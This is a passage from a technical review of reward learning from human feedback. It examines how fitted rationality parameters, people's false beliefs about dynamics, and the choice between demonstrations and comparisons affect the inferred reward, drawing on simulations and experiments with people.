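Pessimism can change which action looks best, which no positive $\beta$ can do. Suppose the true chance of falling from the ledge in the two-route example is 10%. The short route is then worth 6 and the long one 4, but a pessimist with $\tau = -0.1$ values the short route at −1 and takes the long route 99% of the time.

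The fitted $\beta$ also depends on the reward function the learner uses for calibration. If a fall had a reward of 0 instead of −10, the same pessimist would believe the chance of falling was 23%. They would still prefer the short route, but less strongly than a well-informed person, and $\beta = 0.56$ would describe their choices perfectly. But if the learner then uses this $\beta$ in the task where a fall has a reward of −10, it infers a step penalty of −1.7, when the true value is 1. With the default $\beta$ of 1, it would have inferred −0.75, so fitting $\beta$ makes the estimate worse.

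Ghosal and colleagues found the same problem in their grid. They calculated the best-fitting $\beta$ for each reward function, given unlimited data, and measured its variance across reward functions. The variance was low at every level of short-sightedness but higher for optimism, so a $\beta$ fitted to an optimist on one reward function is a poor guide to their behaviour on another.

They also measured how far an optimist's policy was from the Boltzmann-rational policy for each of many reward functions. At $\tau = 40$ and $\tau = -40$, all the reward functions fitted about equally badly, so the learner had little basis for choosing between them. These biases are extreme. At $\tau = 40$, a difference of only 0.1 in value makes the better outcome seem about 55 times more likely relative to the worse one.

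A good fit does not guarantee a good estimate of the reward function either. When short-sighted demonstrators had a discount factor of 0.1, the Boltzmann model fitted their behaviour well and the best $\beta$ hardly varied, but the fitted learner did worse than the oracle. Many different reward functions explained the behaviour about equally well.

Ghosal and colleagues recommend erring towards a low $\beta$ when no accurate estimate is available. For short-sighted demonstrators, a default of 0.5 performed better than a default of 1, and a default of 5 performed worse. A low $\beta$ helps a Bayesian learner with few demonstrations by keeping it close to its prior. In the example of the pessimist, however, a low $\beta$ moves the best-fitting estimate further from the truth.

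### When a false belief makes behaviour more informative

The oracle's success raises the question of how much a learner could infer from biased behaviour if it knew the bias. Chan and colleagues studied this by changing one part at a time of the Bellman equation, the standard formula for the value of each state and action.

| Part of the equation | Simulated biases |
|---|---|
| The choice of the best action | Boltzmann-rational mistakes |
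| The dynamics | Illusion of control; optimism or pessimism |
| The reward | Aversion to losses, with less sensitivity to large amounts |
| The sum of present and future reward | Attention only to the most intense moment |
| The discounting | Three forms of short-sightedness |

Only the biases in the second row are false beliefs about the dynamics. The illusion of control depends on how likely each outcome is, whereas optimism and pessimism also depend on how good the outcome is.

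Chan and colleagues tested these biases in 20 small random environments, each with ten states, two actions and 64 possible reward functions. They scored the learner by its log loss, $-\log P$, where $P$ is the probability it assigns to the true reward function. Lower is better, and a learner that gives all 64 reward functions the same probability has a log loss of about 4.2.

When the learner knew the exact bias, every kind of bias except the distorted sense of gains and losses was, at some strength, more informative than perfect rationality. With demonstrations of 30 steps, the two biases about dynamics gave the best results, first optimism with a strength of 3.16 and then the illusion of control with $n = 0.1$. Despite the name of the bias, someone with $n = 0.1$ underestimates their control. For example, if an action works 70% of the time and otherwise has one particular bad result, they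 believe that it works only 52% of the time.

In a simulation on an icy grid, a demonstrator's false belief can help the learner. The grid contains holes, each with a reward of −10, and two prizes worth between 0 and 4. Moves go in the intended direction 80% of the time and sideways otherwise. In some squares near a hole, a rational person moves away from the hole whatever the prizes are worth, so the learner can't infer anything about the prizes from that move. An optimist in the same square heads for the larger prize, which tells the learner which one is larger.

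Behaviour is informative when people with different reward functions act differently. Chan and colleagues measure this by the mutual information between the reward function and the person's policy, which is how much seeing the whole policy reduces the learner's uncertainty about the reward function, on average. A false belief can increase the mutual information by leading people to take different risks depending on what they want. A false belief can also reduce it, as when Anna and Ben behaved identically despite their opposite goals because they shared a belief about the ledge. In the random environments, many biases made inference harder, especially at extreme strengths.

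A designer should not assume that correcting people's beliefs always makes their demonstrations more useful. But in these simulations, the benefit of wrong beliefs depended on the learner knowing the bias.

### How much it costs to ignore the bias

Chan and colleagues then gave the same demonstrations to a learner that assumed Boltzmann-rational choice with $\beta = 10$. This wrong assumption did far more harm than the differences between the biases. Sometimes the learner would have done better to ignore the demonstrations and keep its prior. In many cases, a learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did better than one that assumed Boltzmann-rationality, so even a rough model of the bias could help.

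An earlier simulation suggests that the loss is much smaller. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, used random fourteen-by-fourteen grids with seven squares with positive or negative rewards. Overconfident demonstrators overestimated the probability of a move's most likely result, and underconfident ones underestimated it. The table shows how much of the maximum reward a robot collected after a learner assumed that each demonstrator was Boltzmann-rational and had correct beliefs. All these demonstrators also made random mistakes.

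| Demonstrator | Share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Correct beliefs | 90.7% |
| Underconfident | 91.3% |
| Overconfident | 84.1% |
| Drawn to nearby rewards without foreseeing it | 77.3% |
| Drawn to nearby rewards but able to foresee it | 74.5% |

Overconfidence cost about 7 percentage points and underconfidence nothing measurable. Both did less harm than an inconsistent attitude to time.

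The learner in these tests used a neural network that only approximated planning, which might have hidden some of the effect. But Shah and colleagues also tested an exact planning method on demonstrators who made no random mistakes. With that method, the robot collected 98.1% of the maximum reward when the demonstrator's beliefs were correct, 97.5% when the demonstrator was overconfident and 98.9% when the demonstrator was underconfident.

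The two groups probably disagree mostly because they measure different things. In the grids of Shah and colleagues, a robot can do well by going to the best square and staying there. The researchers suggest that a learner can often find that square as long as the demonstrator eventually reaches it. The learner may be wrong about every other square without losing much reward. Log loss counts every confident mistake about the reward function, even one that would never affect the robot's behaviour. If the learner gives the true reward function a probability of 1 in 10,000, its log loss is 9.2, more than twice that of a learner that gives all 64 reward functions equal probability.

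False beliefs can do harm even when performance is the measure, despite Shah and colleagues' result. Ghosal and colleagues also measured performance, and found that regret rose with the strength of the optimism or pessimism. In their grid, the colour of every tile on the way to the goal matters, so knowing the best destination is not enough to perform well.

### Underestimated slips and misjudged thrust

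Hong and colleagues used simulations to test their bound on the squared reward error. The first tests used three grids, each eight squares by four. Each grid has a distant goal worth 3, a waypoint worth 1, and lava worth nothing. An agent that enters the waypoint or the lava stays there. The learner is given everything except the value of the goal.

In these grids, 30% of moves go in a direction the simulated person did not intend, but the person believes the percentage is lower. The more control they think they have, the more they prefer the dangerous trip to the goal over the waypoint. For example, if the goal is worth 3 and the person believes their chance of reaching it is 0.6, they value the trip at 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. If the true chance is 0.5, a learner that assumes the person knows this needs a goal worth 3.6 to explain the same value.

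The reward error grew with the size of the false belief, but less than proportionally. It grew fastest in the grid where the false belief changed the person's policy most. The change in policy therefore predicted the reward error better than the size of the false belief did. The same mistake about slipping can greatly affect the learned reward on one map and barely affect it on another.

The set-up also restricted the learner's estimates of the goal's value to between 1 and 4, so the learner could overestimate the true value of 3 by at most 1. If the person in the example believed the chance of reaching the goal was 0.8, their behaviour would point to a value of 4.8, but the estimate would stop at 4. This limit may partly explain why the error levelled off.

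The second set of tests used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The unknown parameter was the pad's horizontal position, as a fraction of the screen's width. The simulated players misjudged how much sideways acceleration a unit of engine power would produce, and the researchers trained a separate policy for each false belief. A player who overestimates the engines uses too little power and lands short of the pad, so a learner could wrongly infer that the pad is closer. Small changes in policy again led to small reward errors. The researchers found the same pattern when they replaced the false belief with incomplete training, to imitate players still learning the game.

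Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing a simplified version and trained a neural network to imitate them. The players generally failed to allow for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways, particularly when the pad was away from the centre. The researchers then gave the learner several models of the player, each mixing the imitation with a near-optimal policy in a different proportion. The reward error fell as the share of the imitation increased, and small errors in the model never led to a very bad estimate.

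This is encouraging, but the test favoured the learner. The demonstrator was the imitation network rather than the people themselves, so the learner's best model was exactly right by construction. Real attempts to model people would not get closer to the truth so directly. The researchers also inferred the mistake about gravity from the crashes without asking the players what they believed, and clumsy use of the controls could cause similar crashes.

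Each of Hong and colleagues' tasks had a single unknown number, so we can infer little from their results about tasks in which the value of every outcome is unknown.

### A test that gives both kinds of feedback the same false belief

None of these simulations shows whether comparisons would have done better. Chan and colleagues, Shah and colleagues, and Hong and colleagues simulated only demonstrations, and *Where Do You Think You're Going?* tested reward learning only on demonstrations from people with false beliefs. Ghosal and colleagues simulated biased comparisons too, but the only bias was short-sightedness.

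That bias also made learning from comparisons worse. Even the oracle recovered the reward function well over a narrower range of discount factors from comparisons than from demonstrations. This makes sense because with a discount factor of 0.5, the first five steps of a trajectory carry 97% of the weight, so the person's answer reveals almost nothing about the rest. A short-sighted demonstrator makes a new choice at every step, which reveals something about the tiles all along the route. Any advantage comparisons have when people are wrong about the dynamics is therefore specific to that kind of bias.

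No published simulation appears to give a person one false belief about the dynamics and then infer a reward function from both their demonstrations and their comparisons. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* and Dandekar and colleagues simulated judges with false beliefs, but did not simulate demonstrators. Zolnouri and Cayci study errors in the learner's model of the dynamics, not in the person's.

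Such a test would not be difficult to run, because Shaheen and colleagues have already made 20 suitable maps for an experiment with people. Each map is a 6-by-12 grid with holes and comes in two versions. Nobody slips in the stable version, but in the slippery version a walker on a tile beside a hole has a one in three chance of falling in. They chose maps whose best routes differ as much as possible between the two versions. A simulated person could believe that the ground is slippery when it is stable, or the reverse, and give both demonstrations and comparisons with the same reward function and $\beta$. The learner would assume the true dynamics in both cases.

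Varying how the simulated person judges would make the test more informative, because comparing finished recordings by return alone would only confirm what the formula already implies. Suppose the person gives a weight of $w$ to the advantage-based score and $1-w$ to the return. In the original two-route example, where the ledge is safe but the person believes that the chance of slipping is 0.3, they prefer the short route with log-odds of $4(1-w) - 2w = 4 - 6w$. A return-based learner therefore infers a step penalty of $1 - 1.5w$. This estimate has the right sign as long as $w$ is below two thirds, and it is as bad as the estimate from demonstrations only when $w$ is 1. A simulation could show whether comparisons still give better estimates than demonstrations on larger maps, with several unknown rewards, and when clips end early.

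The test should also vary the number of answers. More data reduces only the random part of the error, so a type of feedback that does better after ten answers could do worse after a thousand. The test should report the error in the reward parameters as well as regret, both on the original map and on one with different dynamics, because the results of Chan and colleagues and of Shah and colleagues suggest that how serious a false belief appears can depend on the measure.

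## How much each answer tells the learner

Unbiased feedback can still teach the learner very little. Someone comparing two recordings chooses once between two options, while a demonstrator makes a new choice at every step. If it took hundreds of comparisons to replace one demonstration, a designer might reasonably accept some bias from the demonstrator's false beliefs about the dynamics. A learner that chooses its own questions also needs an estimate of how informative each kind of answer would be.

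### Expected information gain

The standard estimate is the expected information gain, the average amount by which an answer reduces the learner's uncertainty about the reward function. Researchers measure this uncertainty as entropy, in bits. A learner has one bit of uncertainty if it considers two reward functions equally likely, and two bits if it considers four equally likely.

Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, write the gain as a difference between two uncertainties:

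$$I = H(c) - \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(c \mid \theta)\big].$$

$H(c)$ is the learner's uncertainty about which option $c$ the person will choose. $H(c \mid \theta)$ is the uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew the reward parameters $\theta$, so it measures how hard the choice is for the person. A good question has an answer that the learner can't predict but the person can easily give. If the learner is trying to find out how fast a car should merge, asking whether 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour is better would split the range of speeds in half, but it would be a poor question because nobody can tell the two options apart.

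A choice among $m$ options provides at most $\log_2 m$ bits, so one comparison provides at most one bit, while a choice among 64 options could provide up to six. In the two-route example, suppose the learner considers only $\theta = 1$ (the person dislikes walking) and $\theta = -1$ (the person enjoys it), and thinks them equally likely. The returns of the finished routes differ by 4. At $\beta = 1$, the person picks the better route 98% of the time, and a comparison provides 0.87 bits. At $\beta = 0.1$, the person picks it only 60% of the time, and a comparison provides 0.03 bits.

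### Why the more informative type depends on beta

In the noiseless case that Jeon and colleagues describe, a demonstration is usually more informative than a comparison because the demonstrator picks from every trajectory they could produce. Ghosal and colleagues calculated the information gain of the best available question of each type in their grid, using the same $\beta$ for every type. They found that demonstrations were more informative at high $\beta$ and comparisons at low $\beta$.

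They explain this with a toy environment that has a few extreme options and many cautious ones. The following example has the same structure, with numbers chosen for illustration. A robot adjusts a room for someone who cares about either its temperature or its lighting, but not both. The person could want the room hot, cold, bright or dim, so the learner starts with two bits of uncertainty. Each of these four directions has one extreme option and nine cautious ones, for a total of 40. An extreme option is worth 3 in the direction the person wants and −3 in the opposite direction. A cautious option is worth 1 or −1. Any change to the thing the person doesn't care about is worth 0.5.

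In a demonstration, the person picks from all 40 options, while in a comparison they pick from two that the robot offers. The table shows the expected information gain in bits.

| Feedback | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Comparison: very hot or very cold | 0.03 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Comparison: very hot or very dim | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.71 | 0.97 |

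At $\beta = 0.5$, a person who can pick anything picks a cautious option 86% of the time, mainly because there are so many of them. That choice is weak evidence because little was at stake. A comparison removes the cautious options and makes the person choose between options that differ a lot. At $\beta = 2$, the person picks an extreme option 78% of the time when free to pick anything, which usually reveals both what they care about and which way they want it to go. A single comparison cannot reveal both because it has only two possible answers.

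Ghosal and colleagues analyse only comparisons between opposite extremes, such as very hot and very cold. The drawback is that the person may not care about temperature at all. If people cared only about temperature, this comparison would be more informative than a demonstration at every positive $\beta$. Comparing very hot with very dim is more informative than comparing very hot with very cold once $\beta$ reaches 1. Using that comparison moves the crossover between comparisons and demonstrations to a higher $\beta$ but does not remove it.

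### The cost of a wrong beta

The learner uses $\beta$ both to choose questions and to interpret the answers. Ghosal and colleagues advise erring towards a low $\beta$, and they support this advice with three propositions about how the learner interprets answers.

The most useful result is Proposition 3, which limits how probable a mistake can be under the true reward function. If someone picks an option that is worse than the best one by $\Delta$, the probability of that choice is at most $e^{-\hat\beta \Delta}$, where $\hat\beta$ is the value the learner assumes. In the two-route example, a person who picks the long route by mistake loses 4 points. Under the true reward function, this mistake has a probability of 12% at $\hat\beta = 0.5$, 1.8% at $\hat\beta = 1$ and about two in a billion at $\hat\beta = 5$. At $\hat\beta = 5$, one such mistake is enough to make the learner reject the true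 reward function.

The learner becomes more confident as $\hat\beta$ increases (Proposition 2). As $\hat\beta$ goes to infinity, the learner keeps only the reward functions under which the person's choice was the best one. This helps if the person chose well and does harm otherwise.

Proposition 1 is meant to show that if the person makes no mistakes, the true reward function is a maximum likelihood estimate for any $\hat\beta$, which would make a low $\hat\beta$ safe. But the proof leaves out the denominator of the Boltzmann formula, and the proposition is false in general. For example, if a flawless person prefers the short route, a step penalty of 2 makes that choice more probable than the true penalty of 1 does, at any positive $\hat\beta$. The weaker claim that holds is that a flawless choice among $m$ options has a probability of at least $1/m$ under the true reward function, so a single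 comparison can't come close to ruling that function out.

The simulations support the advice better than Proposition 1 does. Regret rose sharply when the simulated people were much noisier than the learner assumed. When they were less noisy than it assumed, regret stayed about as low as with the correct $\beta$, although the error in the reward parameters increased.

Underestimating $\beta$ can, however, lead the learner to choose worse questions. Ghosal and colleagues tested this with simulated people whose $\beta$ was 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for switching off the robot. By default, the learner assumed a $\beta$ of 1 for all three. The researchers gave it the correct values for choosing questions, for interpreting answers, for both or for neither. The correct values helped most in choosing questions, because they led the learner to ask for comparisons. Once it had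 asked for them, underestimating how reliable the answers were did little harm.

In another test, the true values of $\beta$ were 1 for demonstrations, 0.5 for comparisons and 0.1 for switching off, but the learner assumed 10 for all three. It still asked mostly for demonstrations, so the correct values mattered more for interpreting answers than for choosing questions. Without them, the learner would have trusted the answers far too much. Separate estimates of $\beta$ also helped considerably when the learner chose questions in a study with seven people.

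### Consistent people with false beliefs

Fitting $\beta$ does not correct for a false belief, because a person with one can consistently pick the worse option. It can also lead the learner to ask for the wrong type of feedback.

Suppose the learner estimates $\beta$ on flat ground, where the person's beliefs are correct, and finds a value of 1 for demonstrations. The person answers comparisons hastily, with a $\beta$ of 0.5. In the two-route example, the learner expects 0.87 bits from a demonstration and 0.47 bits from a comparison, so it asks for a demonstration. But the person wrongly believes that the ledge is slippery, so they take the long route 88% of the time. After seeing them take the long route once, the learner is 98% sure that they enjoy walking.

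The learner's uncertainty has fallen by 0.87 bits, as it expected, but its belief has moved away from the truth. Information gain measures how much the learner expects its uncertainty to fall, which matches what it learns only if its model of the person is right. Averaged over both routes the person might take (using the geometric mean), the probability the learner gives the truth is about 3% after one demonstration and 69% after one comparison.

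Calibrating on a similar ledge would have prevented this. If the learner knows that the step penalty is 1 and sees the person usually take the long route, no positive $\beta$ fits, so its best estimate is zero. The learner then expects to learn nothing from demonstrations and asks for a comparison. Calibration can therefore keep the learner from choosing the wrong type of question, but only if the calibration tasks bring out the same false belief.

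The learner could also account for the person's possible wrong belief when it calculates the information gain. If it assigns a 50% chance to the person considering the ledge slippery, the information gain about $\theta$ from a demonstration drops from 0.87 to 0.32 bits. The comparison still provides 0.47 bits if the person judges by return, so the learner correctly chooses the comparison. Ghosal and colleagues similarly suggest that a robot could ask for a type of feedback that it knows a bias doesn't affect, but they did not test this. If the person judges by advantage, however, the comparison is no safer than the demonstration.

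### What unlimited answers leave undetermined

The value of one answer is a poor guide to the value of many, because later answers may repeat what the learner already knows. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, examine both single answers and sets of answers in machine teaching, where a teacher who already knows the reward function selects feedback to convey it efficiently. They assume that the reward function is a weighted sum of known features and that the teacher makes no mistakes. Each answer rules out some of the possible weights, and the volume of the remaining set measures the ambiguity.

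With unlimited feedback, comparisons leave strictly less ambiguity than demonstrations (their Proposition 1). A demonstration shows that the best trajectory is at least as good as every other trajectory from the same starting state. Comparisons can show this and also rank the inferior trajectories. If a commuter can walk through a courtyard, along a street or across a park, demonstrations reveal only that the courtyard is best. Comparisons also reveal whether the street is better than the park, which a robot needs to know when the courtyard is closed.

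Comparisons leave no more ambiguity than demonstrations, because they include every constraint that demonstrations impose. They leave strictly less only if at least one comparison adds something the demonstrations don't already imply. This assumption seems mild for most tasks, but it fails in the two-route example, where $\theta$ is the only unknown. Without mistakes, either type of feedback shows only that $\theta$ isn't negative.

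The order was different when there were few answers. On a small grid with two kinds of cell, Larian and colleagues drew between 1 and 20 random pieces of feedback of each type, and repeated this 100 times. Demonstrations left less ambiguity on average at every number they tried, and comparisons came close only from about 15 pieces onwards. One demonstration compares the best action with its alternatives at every state it passes through, so it imposes many constraints. The advantage of demonstrations here agrees with the crossover result, since a teacher who makes no mistakes has a very high $\beta$.

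The choice of questions can matter as much as their type. In a second set of grids, which contained lava, randomly chosen comparisons did worse than emergency stops. Random pairs of trajectories rarely differed in how much lava they touched, while the stops mostly came just before the robot entered the lava. When an algorithm chose the grids and the questions, regret on new grids was close to zero for both comparisons and demonstrations.

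None of this allows for a teacher with a false belief, and a small volume doesn't help if the true reward function lies outside it. In the two-route example, someone who makes no random mistakes but wrongly believes that the ledge is slippery always demonstrates the long route. A learner that correctly models the ledge as safe infers that $\theta$ is zero or negative, which rules out its true, positive value. If the same person compares the finished routes by return, the learner infers that $\theta$ is zero or positive. Each type of feedback removes half of a range centred on zero, so we can't tell from the volume which inference is wrong.

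### Using demonstrations and comparisons together

A learner can use both types of answer, and an older approach starts with demonstrations and then moves to comparisons. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) developed a version of this, DemPref, in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, on the view that comparisons are more accurate but less informative than demonstrations. A few demonstrations give the robot a rough belief about the reward function, and the robot then chooses comparisons to narrow it down.

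In simulations by Palan and colleagues, one demonstration plus 10 comparisons worked as well as about 30 comparisons alone in a driving task, 35 in Lunar Lander and 20 with a robot arm. Three demonstrations were worse than one for the arm, which the researchers attribute to the poor quality of demonstrations in that task.

Fifteen people also trained a real robot arm. They preferred the robot that had learned from one demonstration and 15 comparisons to the one that had learned from five demonstrations. Many found the arm hard to control from a keyboard, so the result shows that comparisons can make up for clumsy demonstrations, but not that they can make up for false beliefs.

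Bıyık and colleagues improved DemPref by choosing questions according to information gain. The original rule favoured questions with unpredictable answers, so it would give a top score to showing the person the same trajectory twice, even though the answer would teach the robot nothing. They also proved that demonstrations followed by comparisons provide at least as much information as the reverse order. A demonstration provides the same information whenever it arrives, but an early one helps the robot choose better questions. The proof holds for one question. For several, it assumes that picking the best next question each time produces the best sequence, which is not guaranteed.

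The theorem applies to a learner that will collect both demonstrations and comparisons and interprets them correctly. Ghosal and colleagues address the earlier decision of which type to collect. They reject a general rule of starting with demonstrations, because a noisy demonstrator may provide almost no information.

A person's false belief can also make the recipe stop asking questions too early. In the two-route example, a learner that assumes $\beta = 1$ for both types initially expects a comparison to provide 0.87 bits of information. If it first sees the person demonstrate the long route, it becomes so sure that the person enjoys walking that the expected gain from a comparison falls to 0.09 bits. Bıyık and colleagues' robot stops asking when the best question's expected gain is smaller than the penalty for asking it. If that penalty is 0.1 bits, the robot never asks for the comparison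 that would probably have corrected its mistake.

Their own settings are much safer. In most of their experiments, they assumed a $\beta$ of 0.02 for demonstrations and 1 for comparisons. With those values, the learner in the example would be only 52% sure after the demonstration and would still ask. If it then collected one demonstration for every 15 comparisons indefinitely, its estimate of the step penalty would approach 0.99 with an assumed $\beta$ of 0.02 for demonstrations, and 0.64 with an assumed $\beta$ of 1. Lowering $\beta$ makes the estimate worse when misleading demonstrations are the only evidence, but it limits the damage when comparisons are available too.

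In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) tested a wider mixture of generated feedback in ten simulated control tasks: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions of groups of similar situations, and comparisons between such descriptions. No type was best in every task, and other types matched or beat comparisons in many of them. Reward functions learned from demonstrations often correlated poorly with the true one, yet some produced nearly expert behaviour. With added noise, reward functions learned from ratings and comparisons lost more accuracy than those learned from descriptions.

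Averaging the predictions of all six reward models did as well as the best single type for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. For a two-legged walker, the average did no better than a typical single type, and sometimes worse. Giving less weight to uncertain models did not reliably fix this.

These tests included random noise but no false beliefs. Averaging the two estimates would reduce the error from a false belief but not remove it. In the two-route example, demonstrations give a step penalty of −0.5 and comparisons give 1, so the average is 0.25. Weighting by uncertainty might not help either, because models trained on demonstrations with the same false belief can agree closely on the wrong answer.

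### A separate beta for each answer

A learner that can recognise the affected answers could give them less weight individually. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, do this for comparisons between the answers of language models. Another language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability $D_i$ that a cognitive bias influenced the person's choice $i$. The learner then uses

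$$\beta_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(h - D_i)}},$$

where $h$ is a threshold and $k$ sets how sharply $\beta_i$ falls once $D_i$ passes it. The judge assesses the chosen answer rather than the question, so someone who answers a tricky question correctly keeps their full weight.

The researchers tested the method on questions that tend to provoke biases such as anchoring, in which people rely too heavily on the first piece of information they receive. They simulated people who preferred the biased answer three times as often as the correct one. On the larger of two datasets, a language model answered correctly 42.4% of the time before this training, about 2% after training with a fixed $\beta$ of 1, and 67.6% after training with a separate $\beta$ for each answer. Other fixed values of $\beta$ did no better than 1.

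The fixed values fail because they leave the ratio of three to one unchanged. The learner favours the correct answer to a question only if the $\beta$ of the correct choice is more than three times that of each biased choice. The method therefore depends on how well the judge recognises each bias. For the 21 biases that the judge recognised with more than 85% accuracy, the rate of correct answers was over 80 percentage points higher than with a fixed $\beta$. For the four on which the judge was little better than chance, the difference was at most one point. The researchers also needed some examples with known correct answers to set $h$ and $k$ and to correct the judge's errors.

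They did not test false beliefs about dynamics, which would be harder to handle this way. A judge would have to know both the true dynamics and what the person believes, since a person might take the long route because they enjoy walking. The method also needs some answers that the false belief doesn't affect, to replace those it discounts. If the person believes the ledge is slippery, that belief affects every demonstration near it. Giving those demonstrations less weight helps only if the learner has other evidence, such as comparisons of finished routes.

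## Experiments with people

Researchers choose a simulated person's beliefs and the formula that person uses to judge clips, but with real people they have to find out both. Shaheen and colleagues changed what people believed about the ground in a navigation game and recorded how their feedback changed. Other researchers have studied how people judge clips, which matters because someone who judges finished recordings by return alone would give the same answers whatever they believed about the dynamics.

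### A walk along the cliffs

The trial had 211 participants, mostly students at Arizona State University, with an average age of 20. They helped an elf called Elfie plan walks to a cookie across grids full of holes. The best path runs close to the holes on stable ground but takes a longer route on slippery ground. The researchers calculated these paths using a reward of −1 for each step, 10 for the cookie and −100 for a fall. With a one in three chance of falling, each tile beside a hole lowers the expected reward by about 33 points, so a long detour is worthwhile.

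All participants first saw pictures of dry grass and ice. The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to grassy or icy maps. As a baseline, participants rated how likely Elfie was to slip under each of two plans, one beside the holes and one well away from them, and drew their own path by selecting tiles.

Next, participants read one of two descriptions of the ground, again chosen at random. In the safe instruction, they read that the tiles were stable and that cliff edges were "completely safe". In the danger instruction, they read that the tiles were extremely slippery and sloped towards the cliffs. The goal stayed the same, and neither instruction specified which path to choose, because the researchers wanted to change participants' beliefs without giving them orders.

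Participants then rated the risk of the plan beside the holes again and played three games in random order, with five scored maps in each:

- In the comparison game, they chose between two planned paths, one suited to stable ground and one to slippery ground.
- In the correction game, they dragged points on a planned path to change it.
- In the off-switch game, they could stop a planned walk with an obstacle, and the program then planned a new path from that point. They could use up to five obstacles.

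The researchers scored the feedback from each game by how close the resulting paths were to the best paths for each kind of ground:

$$Y = \frac{d_{\text{stable}} + (125 - d_{\text{slippery}})}{2}.$$

Here $d_{\text{stable}}$ is the average distance from the participant's paths to paths suited to stable ground, and $d_{\text{slippery}}$ is the same for slippery ground. The researchers measured distance by dynamic time warping, which can match two paths even if one has more steps. The number 125 is the distance between a straight path and one that follows the edge of the map. If the two best paths on a map are 125 apart, a participant who picks the stable-ground path scores 0, and one who picks the slippery-ground path scores 125. The researchers then standardised the scores, so the effects below are in standard deviations.

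### How much of the effect ran through beliefs

An instruction could change people's feedback without changing their beliefs. For instance, participants might take the warning as a hint about which answers the researchers wanted. Shaheen and colleagues used mediation analysis to separate this direct effect from the indirect effect, which runs through beliefs. They estimated the instruction's effect on the risk rating ($a$) and the relationship between the risk rating and the feedback among people given the same instruction ($b$). The indirect effect is the product $ab$, and the direct effect is the rest of the instruction's effect on feedback.

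| Effect of the safe instruction, compared with the danger instruction | Grassy maps | Icy maps |
|---|---|---|
| On the risk rating ($a$) | −1.326 | −0.918 |
| Change in feedback per unit of rated risk ($b$) | 0.448 | 0.356 |
| Indirect effect on feedback ($ab$) | −0.593 | −0.327 |
| 95% interval for the indirect effect | −0.920 to −0.292 | −0.547 to −0.149 |
| Direct effect on feedback | −0.475 | −0.662 |

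The negative signs mean that the safe instruction lowered perceived risk and moved feedback towards paths suited to stable ground. Both intervals for the indirect effect exclude zero.

The indirect and direct effects add up to about one standard deviation on both kinds of map. Rated risk accounts for 56% of the total on grassy maps and 33% on icy ones. The true share could be larger, because one rating on a five-point scale is a crude measure of what someone believes about the ground, and errors in that rating would make some of the indirect effect look direct.

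It could also be smaller, because the researchers assigned the instructions at random but could not assign the beliefs. Some participants probably read more carefully than others, and careful readers would both rate the risk as the instruction implied and plan accordingly. Ratings would then correlate with feedback even if the beliefs had no influence. The total effect of the instructions is the most secure result because it depends only on the random assignment.

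Shaheen and colleagues did not infer a reward function from the feedback, so the trial does not show how wrong a learner's estimate would be. The instructions were also drastic, as the researchers acknowledge. People whose beliefs are only slightly wrong would probably change their feedback less.

### Whether the type of feedback mattered

The researchers found no significant difference between comparisons, corrections and off-switch interventions. Tests of whether the effects varied with the type of feedback all gave p-values of at least 0.428 on grassy maps and at least 0.120 on icy maps. The researchers concluded that switching from one type to another "would not remove the risk" when a person's beliefs are wrong.

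That conclusion is reasonable for judging plans, but it doesn't extend to comparing finished recordings, where people can see the outcome. The researchers told participants that they would never see Elfie carry out a plan, and excluded anyone who still failed questions about this after three attempts. They did so because watching Elfie cross safely could have changed participants' beliefs during the experiment. Participants therefore had to predict the outcome of each plan, just as a demonstrator does, and unsurprisingly their beliefs affected all three types of feedback.

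The trial also did not compare any of the three types with demonstrations. Participants drew their baseline path before they read the instruction. They drew more paths at the end, but the researchers left these out because the drawing game always came last, which could have affected the results. Their caution seems justified, since scores on icy maps were 0.168 standard deviations higher in the first game than in the third. Without those paths, the trial cannot show whether the instruction changed demonstrations more than comparisons.

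Even for the three types the researchers did compare, a non-significant difference is not evidence of equality. The paper gives p-values for these tests but no intervals, so we can't tell how large a difference the data allow. The comparison of grassy and icy maps shows that a large difference can remain possible after a non-significant result. The indirect effects on the two kinds of map differed by 0.267, which was not significant, but the interval allowed the effect on grassy maps to be stronger by as much as 0.641, almost twice the whole indirect effect on icy maps. To show that the types are practically equivalent, the researchers would have to choose a range of differences too small to matter and show that the interval lies within it.

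Shaheen and colleagues doubt that showing people the outcomes would always help correct their false beliefs. A cautious person may stop the robot before it tries the cliff edge, and so never see that the edge is safe. People also tend to resist evidence against their beliefs about risk. These are good reasons for doubt, but comparisons don't necessarily require people to correct their beliefs. A designer can choose to show a recording of a safe crossing, and a person who judges by return only has to count what happened in it. However, people may not actually judge recordings that way.

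### First impressions of a self-driving car

Dandekar and colleagues studied people who could see what happened. Participants watched pairs of clips from a driving simulator and chose the clip they preferred in each pair. Both cars in a pair followed the same route for the same amount of time and drove legally, but one drove faster and the other more cautiously. In one pair, one car waited behind a slow vehicle, while the other overtook it and got further along the road.

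Before the comparisons, the researchers showed one group a video of the car driving well and another group a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing. A third group saw no video. The two groups that saw a video then wrote which skills the car should learn. GPT-4, a language model, rated how safe the car seemed in these comments and gave lower ratings to those from the group that saw the crashes.

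The group that saw bad driving preferred the cautious clips more strongly than the group that saw good driving did (p = 0.015). The effect was small (Cliff's delta = 0.31). If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had seen bad driving would have the more cautious answers about two times in three. Neither group differed significantly from the group with no video (p = 0.229 for bad driving and 0.847 for good driving), so we can't tell which video caused the difference.

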